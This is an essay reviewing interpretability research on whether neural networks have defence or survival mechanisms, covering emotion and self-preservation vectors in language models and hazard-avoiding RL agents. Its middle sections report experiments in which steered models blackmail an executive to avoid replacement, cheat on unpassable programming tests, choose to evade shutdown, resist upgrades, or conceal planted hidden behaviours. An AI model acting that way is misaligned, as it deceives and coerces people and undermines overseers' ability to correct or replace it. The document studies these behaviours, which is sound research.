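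In contrast, He and colleagues found only one smallest sufficient set among the heads they searched in each of their six models. The findings are compatible, because carrying the right name across 2,048 pairs of texts is harder than changing the answer to a single question. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), which divides a network's weights into parts instead of its activations, also provides evidence against multiple explanations. Analysing two short pieces of computer code together found 77 parts, 69 of which closely matched parts found by analysing each piece alone. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports circuits for one behaviour that were not interchangeable, so researchers can't assume that different-looking circuits do the same thing.

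Researchers can also test whether two networks use the same method without identifying the method's parts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. They turned each program into 100 networks with different structures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, but the researchers could tell which ones shared a program by comparing their internal activations. Two animals could similarly have the same defence mechanism in different tissue, which is roughly what LeDoux suspects of flies and mammals.

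If two separate sets of parts each suffice for defence, someone who requires a dedicated pathway can say that the system has two pathways, as a mouse apparently does for different kinds of threat. This answer is harder to give if the sets overlap in many ways and no boundary is better than another. The intermediate view has less trouble with such cases because it requires parts that produce the defence, but not that there be only one way to pick them out.

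### When a network makes up for a missing part

An experimenter can also underestimate the importance of a part because the network compensates when that part is removed. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head whose measured effect on the answer is only 0.07 in the intact model. After the researchers removed the main heads, its effect rose to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stayed near zero. Anyone who removed only the backup head would probably have thought it unimportant.

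Sometimes a network appears to repair itself after an experimenter removes a part, although no other part has taken over the job. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that intact models contain parts that lower the score of the answer, and that these parts weaken when an experimenter removes what they oppose. Suppose the main heads add 3 to the score of the right answer, other heads add 1, and an opposing head subtracts 1 whenever the main heads are active. The score is 3. Without the main heads, the opposing head subtracts nothing, so the score is 1. It has dropped by 2 instead of 3, as if another part had made up a third of the loss.

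Both effects can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from a Pythia model, one at a time. As the main contribution shrank, the backup heads contributed more and the opposing heads fell almost to zero.

When researchers remove part of a trained network, the rest can compensate within a single calculation. It does this without learning, since the weights stay fixed during these experiments, whereas a brain may reorganise after a lesion. Even a clean, sudden removal can therefore understate what a part normally does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare neuroscience with mechanistic interpretability and find recurring obstacles to inferring mechanisms from complex neural systems. These obstacles remain even though full access to a network removes the surgical problems of lesion studies.

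### How to divide a network into parts

Geiger and colleagues show that the same system can have different parts under different descriptions. In one example, a circuit with four on-off inputs checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if the two checks agree. The same circuit can also be described with one variable for the first check and another for the final answer, which depends directly on all four inputs. The two descriptions contain the same information, because anyone who knows the first check and the final answer can work out the second.

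But they differ about causes. In the original description, changing the first check while holding the second fixed changes the output, while in the alternative, changing the first check while holding the final-answer variable fixed does not. So whether the first check, changed alone, is a cause of the output depends on what else counts as a part.

This freedom needs limits. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They found translations that made language models with random, untrained weights pass interchange tests perfectly on the task with Mary and John, which such models can't do. This is possible because an untrained network's activations can still contain all the information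 in its input, and a powerful enough translation can work out the answer from that. Without limits on the translation, researchers could find a "threat detector" in a network that had never learned anything, because the translation itself would detect the threats.

If any translation is allowed, a researcher will always find a mechanism. Allowing only directions avoids this but may miss a real mechanism, since Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks store some information in ways that directions don't capture. The intermediate view faced the same difficulty with the word "mechanism", and the best answer seems to be much the same, which is to fix the permitted descriptions in advance and keep them simple enough that a match depends mostly on the network rather than on the description.

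Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the only real one. The best division depends on whether we want to control a network's outputs, understand how it handles new cases or detect deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an example that doesn't use circuits. In the 1990s, researchers sorted the activations of recurrent networks into a limited number of overall states and described the networks as machines that moved between them. A defensive network might similarly have a "calm" state and an "alarmed" one, each a condition of the whole network.

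If Williams and colleagues are right, the question of whether a network has a dedicated defence pathway is incomplete until someone specifies the kind of part, such as neurons or directions. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because once we have chosen directions as the parts, whether removing a certain direction abolishes the network's escapes doesn't depend on our purposes. But their view undermines the claim that a system with no specialised neurons can't have a specialised mechanism.

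Rabiza considers whether networks are mechanisms, since most exist only as arithmetic in ordinary computers, with no physical object for each neuron. He answers that they still have organised parts with functions, which we can describe without describing the hardware. The computer may store the numbers for neighbouring neurons anywhere in its memory, so if a mechanism must be in one place, that place can only be a region of the network's diagram.

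He also describes an unusually thorough way to test whether a division is right. Researchers at OpenAI identified the groups of neurons that detect curves in an image-recognition network and worked out how each group used the ones before it. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand according to this account. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the trained ones. Circuits found by pruning don't provide this kind of evidence, because pruning can find a circuit without anyone understanding how it works.

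Locating a part exactly does not establish what it represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish a representation's vehicle, such as a direction, from its content, which is what it stands for. If removing one direction stopped a language model from responding to snakes, hawks and armed men as dangerous, the experimenter would have found the vehicle, but its content might be danger to the model, danger to a person in the text, or only something people write about in frightening stories.

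## Threat and emotion representations found in trained models

Researchers have found directions for fear, desperation and self-preservation in several language models. Much of the debate is about whose danger, if anyone's, these directions represent.

### Fear and desperation in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "afraid", "desperate" and "calm". For each word they had Claude write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion but the story never names it. They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion e. Subtracting the average over all emotions gave one direction for each,

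vₑ = aₑ − ā,

which they call an emotion vector. They also removed from each vector the patterns that varied most in emotionally neutral text. This method returns a single direction for "afraid" whether or not the model uses only one.

Some of the vectors respond to danger. When a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is poisonous in large amounts, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the dose rises from safe to dangerous. In another prompt, a cheerful user says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. Versions of this prompt with doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams differ by one digit, and the model's early layers responded to them in much the same way. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was clearly more active for the overdose. The user expresses no fear, so the vector must be responding to something about the situation. This is close to the evaluation that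 LeDoux requires of a survival circuit, except that the danger is to the user.

To find out whether the vectors influence behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's activations while it ran, a technique called steering. If h is an activation and L is the average length of activations in that layer, steering at strength α gives

h′ = h + αL(v/|v|).

A strength of 0.05 therefore moves the activation by a twentieth of its usual length along the chosen direction, and a negative strength moves it the opposite way.

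In one test the model played Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66 per cent. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero.

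The same vectors also affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks, a quite different kind of misbehaviour. The researchers gave it seven tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass, so it could either admit this or cheat. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1, and about 70 per cent of the time when steered towards it at the same strength. In one transcript, the steered model cheated without visible signs of desperation in its text.

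These results are much stronger evidence of an internal cause than a record of blackmail would be. Changing one condition changed several behaviours, as changing Scarantino's latent variable should. But cheating on a programming test doesn't protect anything, and the "desperate" vector also became active when the model had used much of its token budget on a long programming job. The vector seems to represent a desperate need to reach a goal when time or options are running out, and being replaced is one of several things that can bring about that state.

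The other vectors don't fit a single scale of fear either. Steering towards "happy" reduced blackmail, as did steering towards "sad". Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model expressed few moral reservations about it. If "nervous" and "desperate" both measured how threatened Alex was, steering towards either should have changed blackmail in the same direction.

An animal's defensive state also changes more than its choice of action. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) compare Claude's vectors with what emotions do in animals, and conclude that the vectors change what the model writes without reorganising its attention, decision speed or motivation. A rat stops eating when it hears the tone. The equivalent would be a model that met a threat in one part of a task and then dropped unrelated work, or searched the rest of the text for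 more threats.

### One direction or many parts

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the first stage of this work on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to be an assistant. Using 205,200 new stories, again written by Claude, Hollowell obtained vectors arranged much as in the original study. Their main dimension, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, accounted for 26.7 per cent of the variation, compared with about 27 per cent in the original. A model can evidently acquire this arrangement by learning to predict what people write, before anyone trains it to act on its own behalf.

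Hollowell also found reasons for caution in interpreting the vectors. At least 52 per cent of them were most active on pieces of text that express no concept by themselves. When a passage contained the emotion's name, the vector peaked on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time. Researchers often interpret a vector by reading the passages that activate it most, and these figures suggest that the peaks can mislead them. Hollowell did not repeat the steering experiments, which are the main reason to think the vectors affect behaviour.

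*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces the expression of six basic emotions to a hierarchy of neurons and attention heads, rather than starting from a direction. Adjusting these parts set the emotional tone of the model's text more accurately than steering along a direction or asking for the tone in the prompt. The paper describes the result as "distributed internal computation".

Both approaches can be right, because many parts can contribute to a signal that later layers read along one direction, much as nine classes of cell in a fish's hypothalamus converge on the same brainstem neurons. Blackmail is probably less concentrated than the refusal of harmful requests, since Sofroniew and colleagues expect many other representations and circuits to take part in it, though they did not try to list them.

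### A direction for self-preservation

In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system must either accept being shut down or do something unethical to avoid it. In one, a system that allocates medical resources can secretly tamper with the test results of a rival that may replace it. They also extracted a "self-preservation" vector from three open models with about 8 billion weights each, by comparing a model's activations when it displays the trait with its activations when it does not.

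On average, activations lay further along this vector when a model chose to save itself than when it accepted shutdown. That finding alone is weak, because the researchers averaged the activations over the model's written response, and a response that argues for survival will contain more about survival. Steering gives better evidence, because adding the vector made the models choose to save themselves more often and subtracting it made them do so less often, although large changes in either direction could damage their general performance.

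The rates depended on how the researchers asked. In one version, each model wrote a "superficial thought" for the user and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see, and made a choice in each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose to save itself in 45.9 per cent of its inner thoughts, but in only 4.1 per cent of cases when the researchers asked for a single thought. Asking for a secret thought probably invites the model to write a character with something to hide, and Lu and colleagues say that they can't determine what a model's real thoughts are. Since the rates differ elevenfold, someone who holds the dispositional view would at least have to specify which form of the question is among the conditions under which the disposition appears.

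### Punished squares in a maze

In all these experiments, the model reads about a threat, whereas a small animal learns about hazards by running into them. The closest equivalent in a language model is a maze experiment in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han et al., 2026). Each square held one of three emoji, chosen because none had pleasant or unpleasant associations. One emoji earned a reward, one a larger penalty and one a tiny penalty. The model read which emoji lay to the north, east, south and west, answered with a direction, and learned from the rewards and penalties.

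The researchers then averaged the model's activations on routes that ended on a penalised square and subtracted the average for other routes. They did the same for rewarded squares, and the two vectors pointed in almost opposite directions. When they added the penalty vector during unrelated tasks, the model refused more requests, became less confident in its answers, described itself more negatively, and kept interrupting sound reasoning to look for mistakes.

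Adding the vector had the same effects on models that had never been trained in the maze. Han and colleagues infer that training had attached the penalties to an existing axis, which they describe as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. The finding held across several model families. This axis overlaps only slightly with the pleasant–unpleasant dimension of the emotion vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.12 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0).

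In this experiment, a kind of harm the model had itself encountered, though only as a penalty in training, activated a general state with several effects. Han and colleagues measured the axis at the end of a route, when the model was stepping on to the square. As the philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?*, they did not show that the model uses the axis to compare possible moves or to learn which squares to avoid. A trained model does steer round the penalised squares, but this axis may only record how badly things have gone. Second-guessing a sum also does not obviously defend the model against anything.

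The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) comes closer to an escape response. The researchers had models compare pairs of conversations and say which had made them "more happy" or "less sad", then fitted a scale to the answers. They also gave models a command that would end a conversation at any time. Models tended to use the command more in kinds of conversation that ranked low on the scale, although the relation was much stronger in some models than others.

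According to Williams, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) predicted the preferences of 12 open models with 82.9 per cent accuracy. The scale fitted to the models' own choices reached 84.6 per cent, so the activations contain almost all the information needed to predict the choices. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. The researchers did not change the activations to see whether the models would then leave conversations more often. Williams suggests that the models may simply have learned which requests are inappropriate, and that this knowledge both leads them to end the conversation and lowers its score.

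Williams describes work in which a team led by Gilg found a direction in Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, that tracked how much the model preferred one task to another. Steering along this direction made Gemma choose tasks it would otherwise have passed over. But removing it left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model from another company. The direction can influence Gemma's choices, but other parts of the network must be able to produce its ordinary choices without it.

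### Whether the state lasts

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state in Claude that outlasts its cause, as some effects of light stimulation do in mice, but did not find one. Their emotion vectors followed whichever emotion mattered for the next few words. In a sentence about a frightened friend and a calm one, the active vector changed as the sentence moved from one friend to the other.

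They also trained a classifier to tell which of 15 emotions a speaker was feeling, even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. It was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary text it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

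Some emotional context does carry forward. In one pair of prompts, a user says her marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers still represented the party description slightly differently in the two cases, and the difference grew just before the model replied.

A language model doesn't have to hold a state the way a brain does, because its attention heads can retrieve information from earlier text at every step. Suppose one woman receives a threatening letter and stays anxious all afternoon, while another has no lasting moods but rereads the letter before each decision. They might be equally wary, but if someone burned the letter, the second woman would at once behave as if nothing had happened. As far as Sofroniew and colleagues can tell, Claude is more like the second woman, although they acknowledge that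 their methods could have missed a lasting state.

There is good evidence of locatable mechanisms in animals. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) cites an experiment on a line attractor in the hypothalamus, a set of activity patterns that a group of cells can sustain after the cause of the activity has stopped. The effects of stimulation that pushed the cells along this line added up and persisted, while the effects of stimulation that pushed them off it faded. The paper presents this as a model for testing artificial networks, and says it isn't evidence that language models have such a mechanism.

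The steering experiments can't settle whether the effect persists after steering stops, because they were designed to answer another question. Sofroniew and colleagues steered throughout the blackmail test, and Lu and colleagues added their vector at every step of the response. Even if they had stopped halfway, the model could still have read the frantic sentences already written, so any lasting effect might have come from the text.

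### Whose danger it is

In one transcript from the blackmail tests, the "desperate" vector rises sharply when the model reads an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep his affair secret. It rises again when the model infers that new restrictions on Alex will begin within minutes. The vector therefore responds to the desperation of Kyle, who threatens Alex, as well as to Alex's own. Steering with it might have changed how the model read Kyle's emails as well as how it represented Alex's position.

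Sofroniew and colleagues examined this more systematically with dialogues in which each speaker had a different emotion. The model represented the current speaker's emotion with one set of directions and the other speaker's with a second, nearly perpendicular set. It used the same two sets whether the speakers were a human and an AI assistant or two characters called Person 1 and Person 2. The researchers found no significant sign of a set reserved for the Assistant, the character the model plays when it answers users.

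Williams thinks this counts against reading the vectors as emotions that belong to the model. An actor can keep track of a character's pain without being in pain, and the vectors may likewise be closer to beliefs about how a character feels. The same vectors are active when a user asks Claude to play a sad character and when Claude expresses sadness without being asked. Williams accepts that people probably use overlapping machinery for their own emotions and other people's, so the overlap doesn't prove that the model has no emotions of its own.

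A survival circuit doesn't require feelings or a sense of self, so a model could have one that defends a character it is playing. When the model writes Alex's next action, Alex is the present speaker, so the directions for the present speaker represent Alex's condition. If a threat to Alex changes that condition, and the change makes Alex act to remove the threat, then something inside the model is organising Alex's defence. Sofroniew and colleagues reject the idea that the vectors are "just" character simulation for a similar reason. They argue that the model does all its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever affects the character also affects the model's actions.

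But an animal's defence circuit protects the body that contains it, whereas what is defended here is a character in a story about an office. Nothing Kyle does could harm the network, which would presumably use the same directions to help a cornered spy in a novel. Some philosophers hold that if language models have mental states at all, those states belong to the characters the models produce, not to the models. One could similarly say that Alex has a defensive mechanism and the network merely runs it. Williams is inclined to see this as role-play instead, partly because a fairly localised set of activations seems to determine which character the model plays. That reminds him of a person keeping a part in mind, not of how people come to have personalities.

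Developers can also change how the character responds to its own situation. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the base version of Claude how it felt about Anthropic retiring it, it replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. After further training, the "brooding" vector was much more active on the same question, and the model replied that there would be something unsettling about obsolescence if it had anything like continuous experience. Neither reply is good evidence of what the model would do to avoid being retired, even though only the second seems to come from a model with any stake in the outcome.

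In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) found that base models from three families expressed distress about equally often, but training as an assistant made Google's Gemma express more of it and the other two express less. Further training on only 280 pairs of better and worse replies reduced Gemma's highly frustrated responses from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The improvement held across types of question, users' tones and lengths of conversation. One possible explanation is that many causes of frustration act through one shared state, which the training weakened. Another, equally consistent with the results, is that the training left that state alone and changed only whether the model put it into words. Behaviour can't distinguish these possibilities.

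### Survival or unfinished work

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions whether the Claude vectors represent emotions at all. People describe situations in emotional language, so a direction built from stories about desperate characters will also capture what their situations have in common, such as a deadline and no good options. On this reading, the vector captures only the part of the model's representation of its situation that lines up with human emotions. The two readings make different predictions about measurements in the system card (the published safety report) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, and the paper proposes using those measurements to decide between them.

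Whichever reading is right, the case for a defensive mechanism changes little, because a survival circuit has to recognise threatening situations but needn't involve emotions. The more serious question is whether the model responds to the situations in these experiments because they threaten its survival or because they threaten its task.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that a survival circuit can be a distributed disposition. A system trained to pursue goals competently, with tools and enough knowledge of its circumstances, can appear to protect itself simply because it can't finish its work once it is shut down. The paper adds that in some experiments researchers removed every ethical way out or announced an imminent shutdown to provoke rare behaviour. It concludes that such results do not demonstrate a survival drive like an animal's.

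One of Lu and colleagues' experiments seems to support this. They added short passages to their scenarios to see which would make models more willing to save themselves. In Qwen3-8B, the rate of self-preservation rose from 8.2 per cent to 14.6 per cent with a passage about the good the model had done for society, 17.5 per cent with one about long-term benefits, and 46.4 per cent with one about completing its mission. The mission passage also had the largest effect in the other two models. But in that passage they also told the model that shutdown would turn it into an inactive and useless thing, which complicates the comparison because it appeals to survival as much as to duty.

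The best evidence for the other side comes from how models respond to different descriptions of their successor. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models resisted an upgrade that would replace them. Calling the new model a "competitor" increased this bias by 5 percentage points. Calling it a "finetuned version" of the current model reduced the bias by 8.7 points in a standard model and by 16.5 points in one that reasons at length before answering. Some bias remained even when the model was instructed to accept replacement.

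A system whose only goal was to complete the work should have no preference between a related successor and a competing one. But it might use the label to predict how well the successor would do the job, since a refined version of a working system is usually a safer choice than an unknown one. These measurements cover only behaviour, so they can't show whether the word "competitor" acts through something like the self-preservation vector or only through a judgement about software upgrades.

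## How to test a trained model for a defensive mechanism

In the language-model experiments it was hard to say whose danger the model was responding to. This is easier to tell for an agent in a simulated world, where a hazard can reduce the agent's own health or end its run. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained such agents in ForageWorld, a landscape with lakes to drink from, cows to eat and predators that chase any agent they see. Each agent is a recurrent network, with 512 hidden units in most experiments. It sees only a small window of its surroundings and earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. The trained agents explored each new landscape, returned to places where they had found food, and typically slept in corners, where predators reached them less often.

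Suppose researchers take Simmons-Edler and colleagues' environment, which already has one hazard, add lava and floor tiles that give a shock, and train an agent until it avoids all three. Simmons-Edler and colleagues were studying memory and planning, not defence, but other researchers have tried most of the steps needed to find out whether such an agent has a defensive mechanism.

### Deciding in advance what counts

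The researchers first write down the threats, the conditions and the suitable responses, as the dispositional criterion requires. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) already describes some measures of defence, for agents that crossed small grids containing lava, moving obstacles or shock tiles. The measures are how far each agent stayed from threats, how often it turned back, how much it kept to the walls, and how often it "froze", defined as making three or more turns in a row. In the foraging world, the researchers could also measure interrupted meals and time spent out of a predator's sight.

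The test also needs comparison events, such as finding food or meeting a harmless animal that moves like a predator. Without these, a component that registers any sudden movement could be mistaken for a threat detector.

Next, researchers check that the model shows the behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 language models that other researchers had trained to have hidden habits. To pass, a model had to show its habit on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Seven passed. In the other six, a search for the mechanism could have failed simply because there was little behaviour to explain.

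Finally, the researchers set aside half of the landscapes for later. They look for the mechanism using only predators and lava, so that the shock tiles can serve as a test.

### Finding candidates

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, provide the closest precedent for the next step. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Before looking inside the agent, they decided which concepts it would need for planning, such as the direction in which it will next push a box off a given square. They then trained probes to read these concepts from the agent's activations. Similar probes given only the board did much worse, so the agent had computed information that was hard to read directly from the board.

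For the forager, the obvious concept to look for is danger. Researchers can test whether a moment is dangerous by copying the simulation at that moment, making the copied agent carry on as if no threat were there, and recording whether it gets hurt. They can't define danger by the harm the original agent goes on to suffer, because a good agent rarely suffers any. Subtracting the agent's average activations in similar safe moments from its average activations in dangerous ones gives a candidate direction for danger. Single units and groups of units are also candidates.

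The signal for a defensive mechanism may well be spread across a model's internal variables. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained small agents to find three resources and avoid three threats on a 7 × 7 grid. Information that predicted an agent's later success was spread over several kinds of internal variable. Probes could still detect when an agent was low on energy after Hayes removed every variable explicitly related to energy. They were worse at predicting threat events.

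Sparse autoencoders can supply thousands more candidates, but they may miss the right ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. Three types of autoencoder accounted for 67 to 73 per cent of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features.

A candidate that is easy to detect or often active may have little effect on the model's behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours in a language model and found that the distance between positive and negative examples along a direction didn't predict how well steering along it worked. In the game-playing agent studied in *Prism* (2026), the most common internal concept was active 33 per cent of the time, and disabling it reduced the agent's win rate by 9.4 percentage points. Disabling another concept, active 15.4 per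 cent of the time, reduced the win rate by 48.2 points.

### Five tests

The researchers then intervene on each candidate. Taking a direction as the example, they would run five tests:

- **Sufficiency.** They add the direction while the agent is feeding in a landscape without hazards. It should stop eating and retreat.
- **Necessity.** They remove the direction while a predator approaches. The agent should defend itself less.
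- **Specificity.** They remove the direction where there are no hazards. The agent should still find food and water and remember its way around.
- **Coordination.** They weaken the direction in steps. Detours, hiding and interrupted meals should all decline together, as they would if one shared state drove them.
- **Transfer.** They repeat the other tests with shock tiles, and then with a hazard new to the agent, such as falling rocks, once it has had a little experience of them.

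The sufficiency test has worked well in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution, and added the agent's own representation of the long solution to its activations. When they did this at the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random directions of similar size. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.1 per cent with random directions.

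If the researchers tested specificity by measuring feeding among predators, an agent that no longer fled would soon die and stop gathering food. They would then conclude that defence and feeding shared a mechanism even if the two were separate. The coordination test can also mislead, because removing the agent's ability to turn would weaken all of its defences at once. Coordinated changes are therefore evidence of a defensive state only if the agent can still move normally.

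To test whether a candidate mechanism is necessary, researchers should replace its activations with values from safe moments rather than zeros, and remove candidates together as well as one at a time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity pattern recovered almost at once, but it did not recover in time when they silenced both sides. Each side could restore the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have shown.

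### Why most hits may be false

Suppose researchers test 10,000 candidates, and a candidate that does nothing has a 1 per cent chance of passing. If none is real, they should still expect 100 hits. If 20 are real and the test detects 80 per cent of them, they should expect 16 real hits and about 100 false ones, so roughly six hits in seven would be false.

The simplest remedy is to retest the hits in the landscapes set aside earlier. At the same error rates, about 13 real hits and one false one will survive. The researchers could instead set a stricter threshold at the start, accepting a candidate only if chance alone would produce its result one time in a million. This keeps the chance of any false hit below 1 per cent. But they would then need many more trials to detect small effects, since He and colleagues show that the number of trials needed to certify a difference grows with the inverse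 square of its size.

Retesting rules out chance results but doesn't catch consistent mistakes. If all the hazards happen to be dark, a direction that tracks darkness will pass again in every landscape that follows the same rules, so the later landscapes should differ in colour and layout. Language models have a similar problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that researchers found.

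*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis at the time made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so it found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations in the photographs. The paper recommends running the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. Some results look strong compared with chance but not compared with this copy, because even a random network preserves information about its input.

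### Comparison with random directions

Any large enough push will disturb a network, so researchers also need to check whether a random push has the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three controls for a language model: random directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and directions that disturbed unrelated text as much as the real ones did. The real directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while the controls had effects near zero.

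One random direction is too few as a control, because it may have its own effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the share of one type of event in a model's stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) shows how many random control directions a test needs. A direction that beats all B random ones has a p-value (the probability of doing so well by luck) of 1/(B + 1). With three kinds of control and the usual correction for three comparisons, 100 controls of each kind give a p-value of at least 3/101, or about 3 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent takes at least 299 of each kind.

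They compared a direction that made a model less inclined to agree with whatever the user said against 320 random directions and 320 made by scrambling the examples. It beat all the random directions, but four of the scrambled ones beat it. All four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the real direction, so the scrambling had in effect reproduced it. Losing to such a control is weak evidence against the real direction. For the forager, the researchers should therefore report how closely each control resembles the candidate and how often the controls beat it.

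### Practising on networks with known mechanisms

Researchers can check a search method by first trying it on networks whose mechanisms they already know. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 85 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) for this purpose. Its makers converted simple programs into network weights, then trained a new network for each program to carry out the same steps with weights more like those ordinary training produces.

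The foraging researchers could similarly build several agents. In one, a single threat unit would drive every defence. In another, the same signal would be spread over all 512 units, and in a third, each hazard would have its own reflex. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) could be a starting point, since its agents learn from a designed fear signal with an adjustable threshold. The researchers would still have to check that the trained network uses the signal when it acts.

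The test also needs agents without a defensive mechanism. An agent trained in a world with no hazards is an easy case. A harder case is an agent like the light-following creature, which stays safe only because all the food grows far from the hazards. If the search finds a defensive mechanism in that agent, it can't distinguish defence from luck. Whoever runs the search shouldn't know which agents have a defensive mechanism.

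### How well current tools work

Researchers can now recover known circuits in small artificial networks fairly well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests interpretability methods on a network built to contain a known circuit. Each method ranks the network's connections, and its score is the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5. Random rankings scored 0.44 and the best method 0.81. Swapping activations on one connection at a time scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that it may miss what several connections do together.

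Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a separate network on known circuits and tested it on 16 cases it had not seen. Its median score was 0.946, competitive with existing methods on the same cases. Even a method that scores about 0.95 can produce many false finds when the circuit is small. If 100 of a network's 10,000 connections belong to the circuit, such a method might pick out 80 of them along with about 700 that don't belong. Tan and colleagues point out that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real model, so nobody can calculate the same score for one.

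In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, the best way to find a variable in a model was to state a hypothesis about it and then train a direction to fit. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. This favours defining danger before searching the model for it.

The usual test of a circuit can also favour the wrong one. Researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and score how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, this score favoured the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. Replacing the signals had changed the conditions in which the circuit worked, and restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 selected errors.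 Stronger guarantees exist only for small networks so far. Those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had between 8 and 72 components.

Auditors face a harder task when they don't know what behaviour to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it had learned not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed the model's activations raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent in models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference in models that had learned it from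 example conversations.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether these tools' results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The foraging researchers have the advantage of knowing which behaviour they want to explain, but they can't assume that a mechanism that arose in training will be as easy to find as one that was planted.

### Reading the results

Suppose that 12 of the 512 units pass all five tests and so form a small dedicated circuit. This result satisfies both someone who requires a dedicated pathway and someone who requires only a mechanism. On the dispositional view, the agent already qualified by its behaviour, and the 12 units only make it more likely that it will defend itself in new conditions. If the same units later turn out to help the agent find lakes, they may no longer count as a dedicated pathway but still count as a mechanism.

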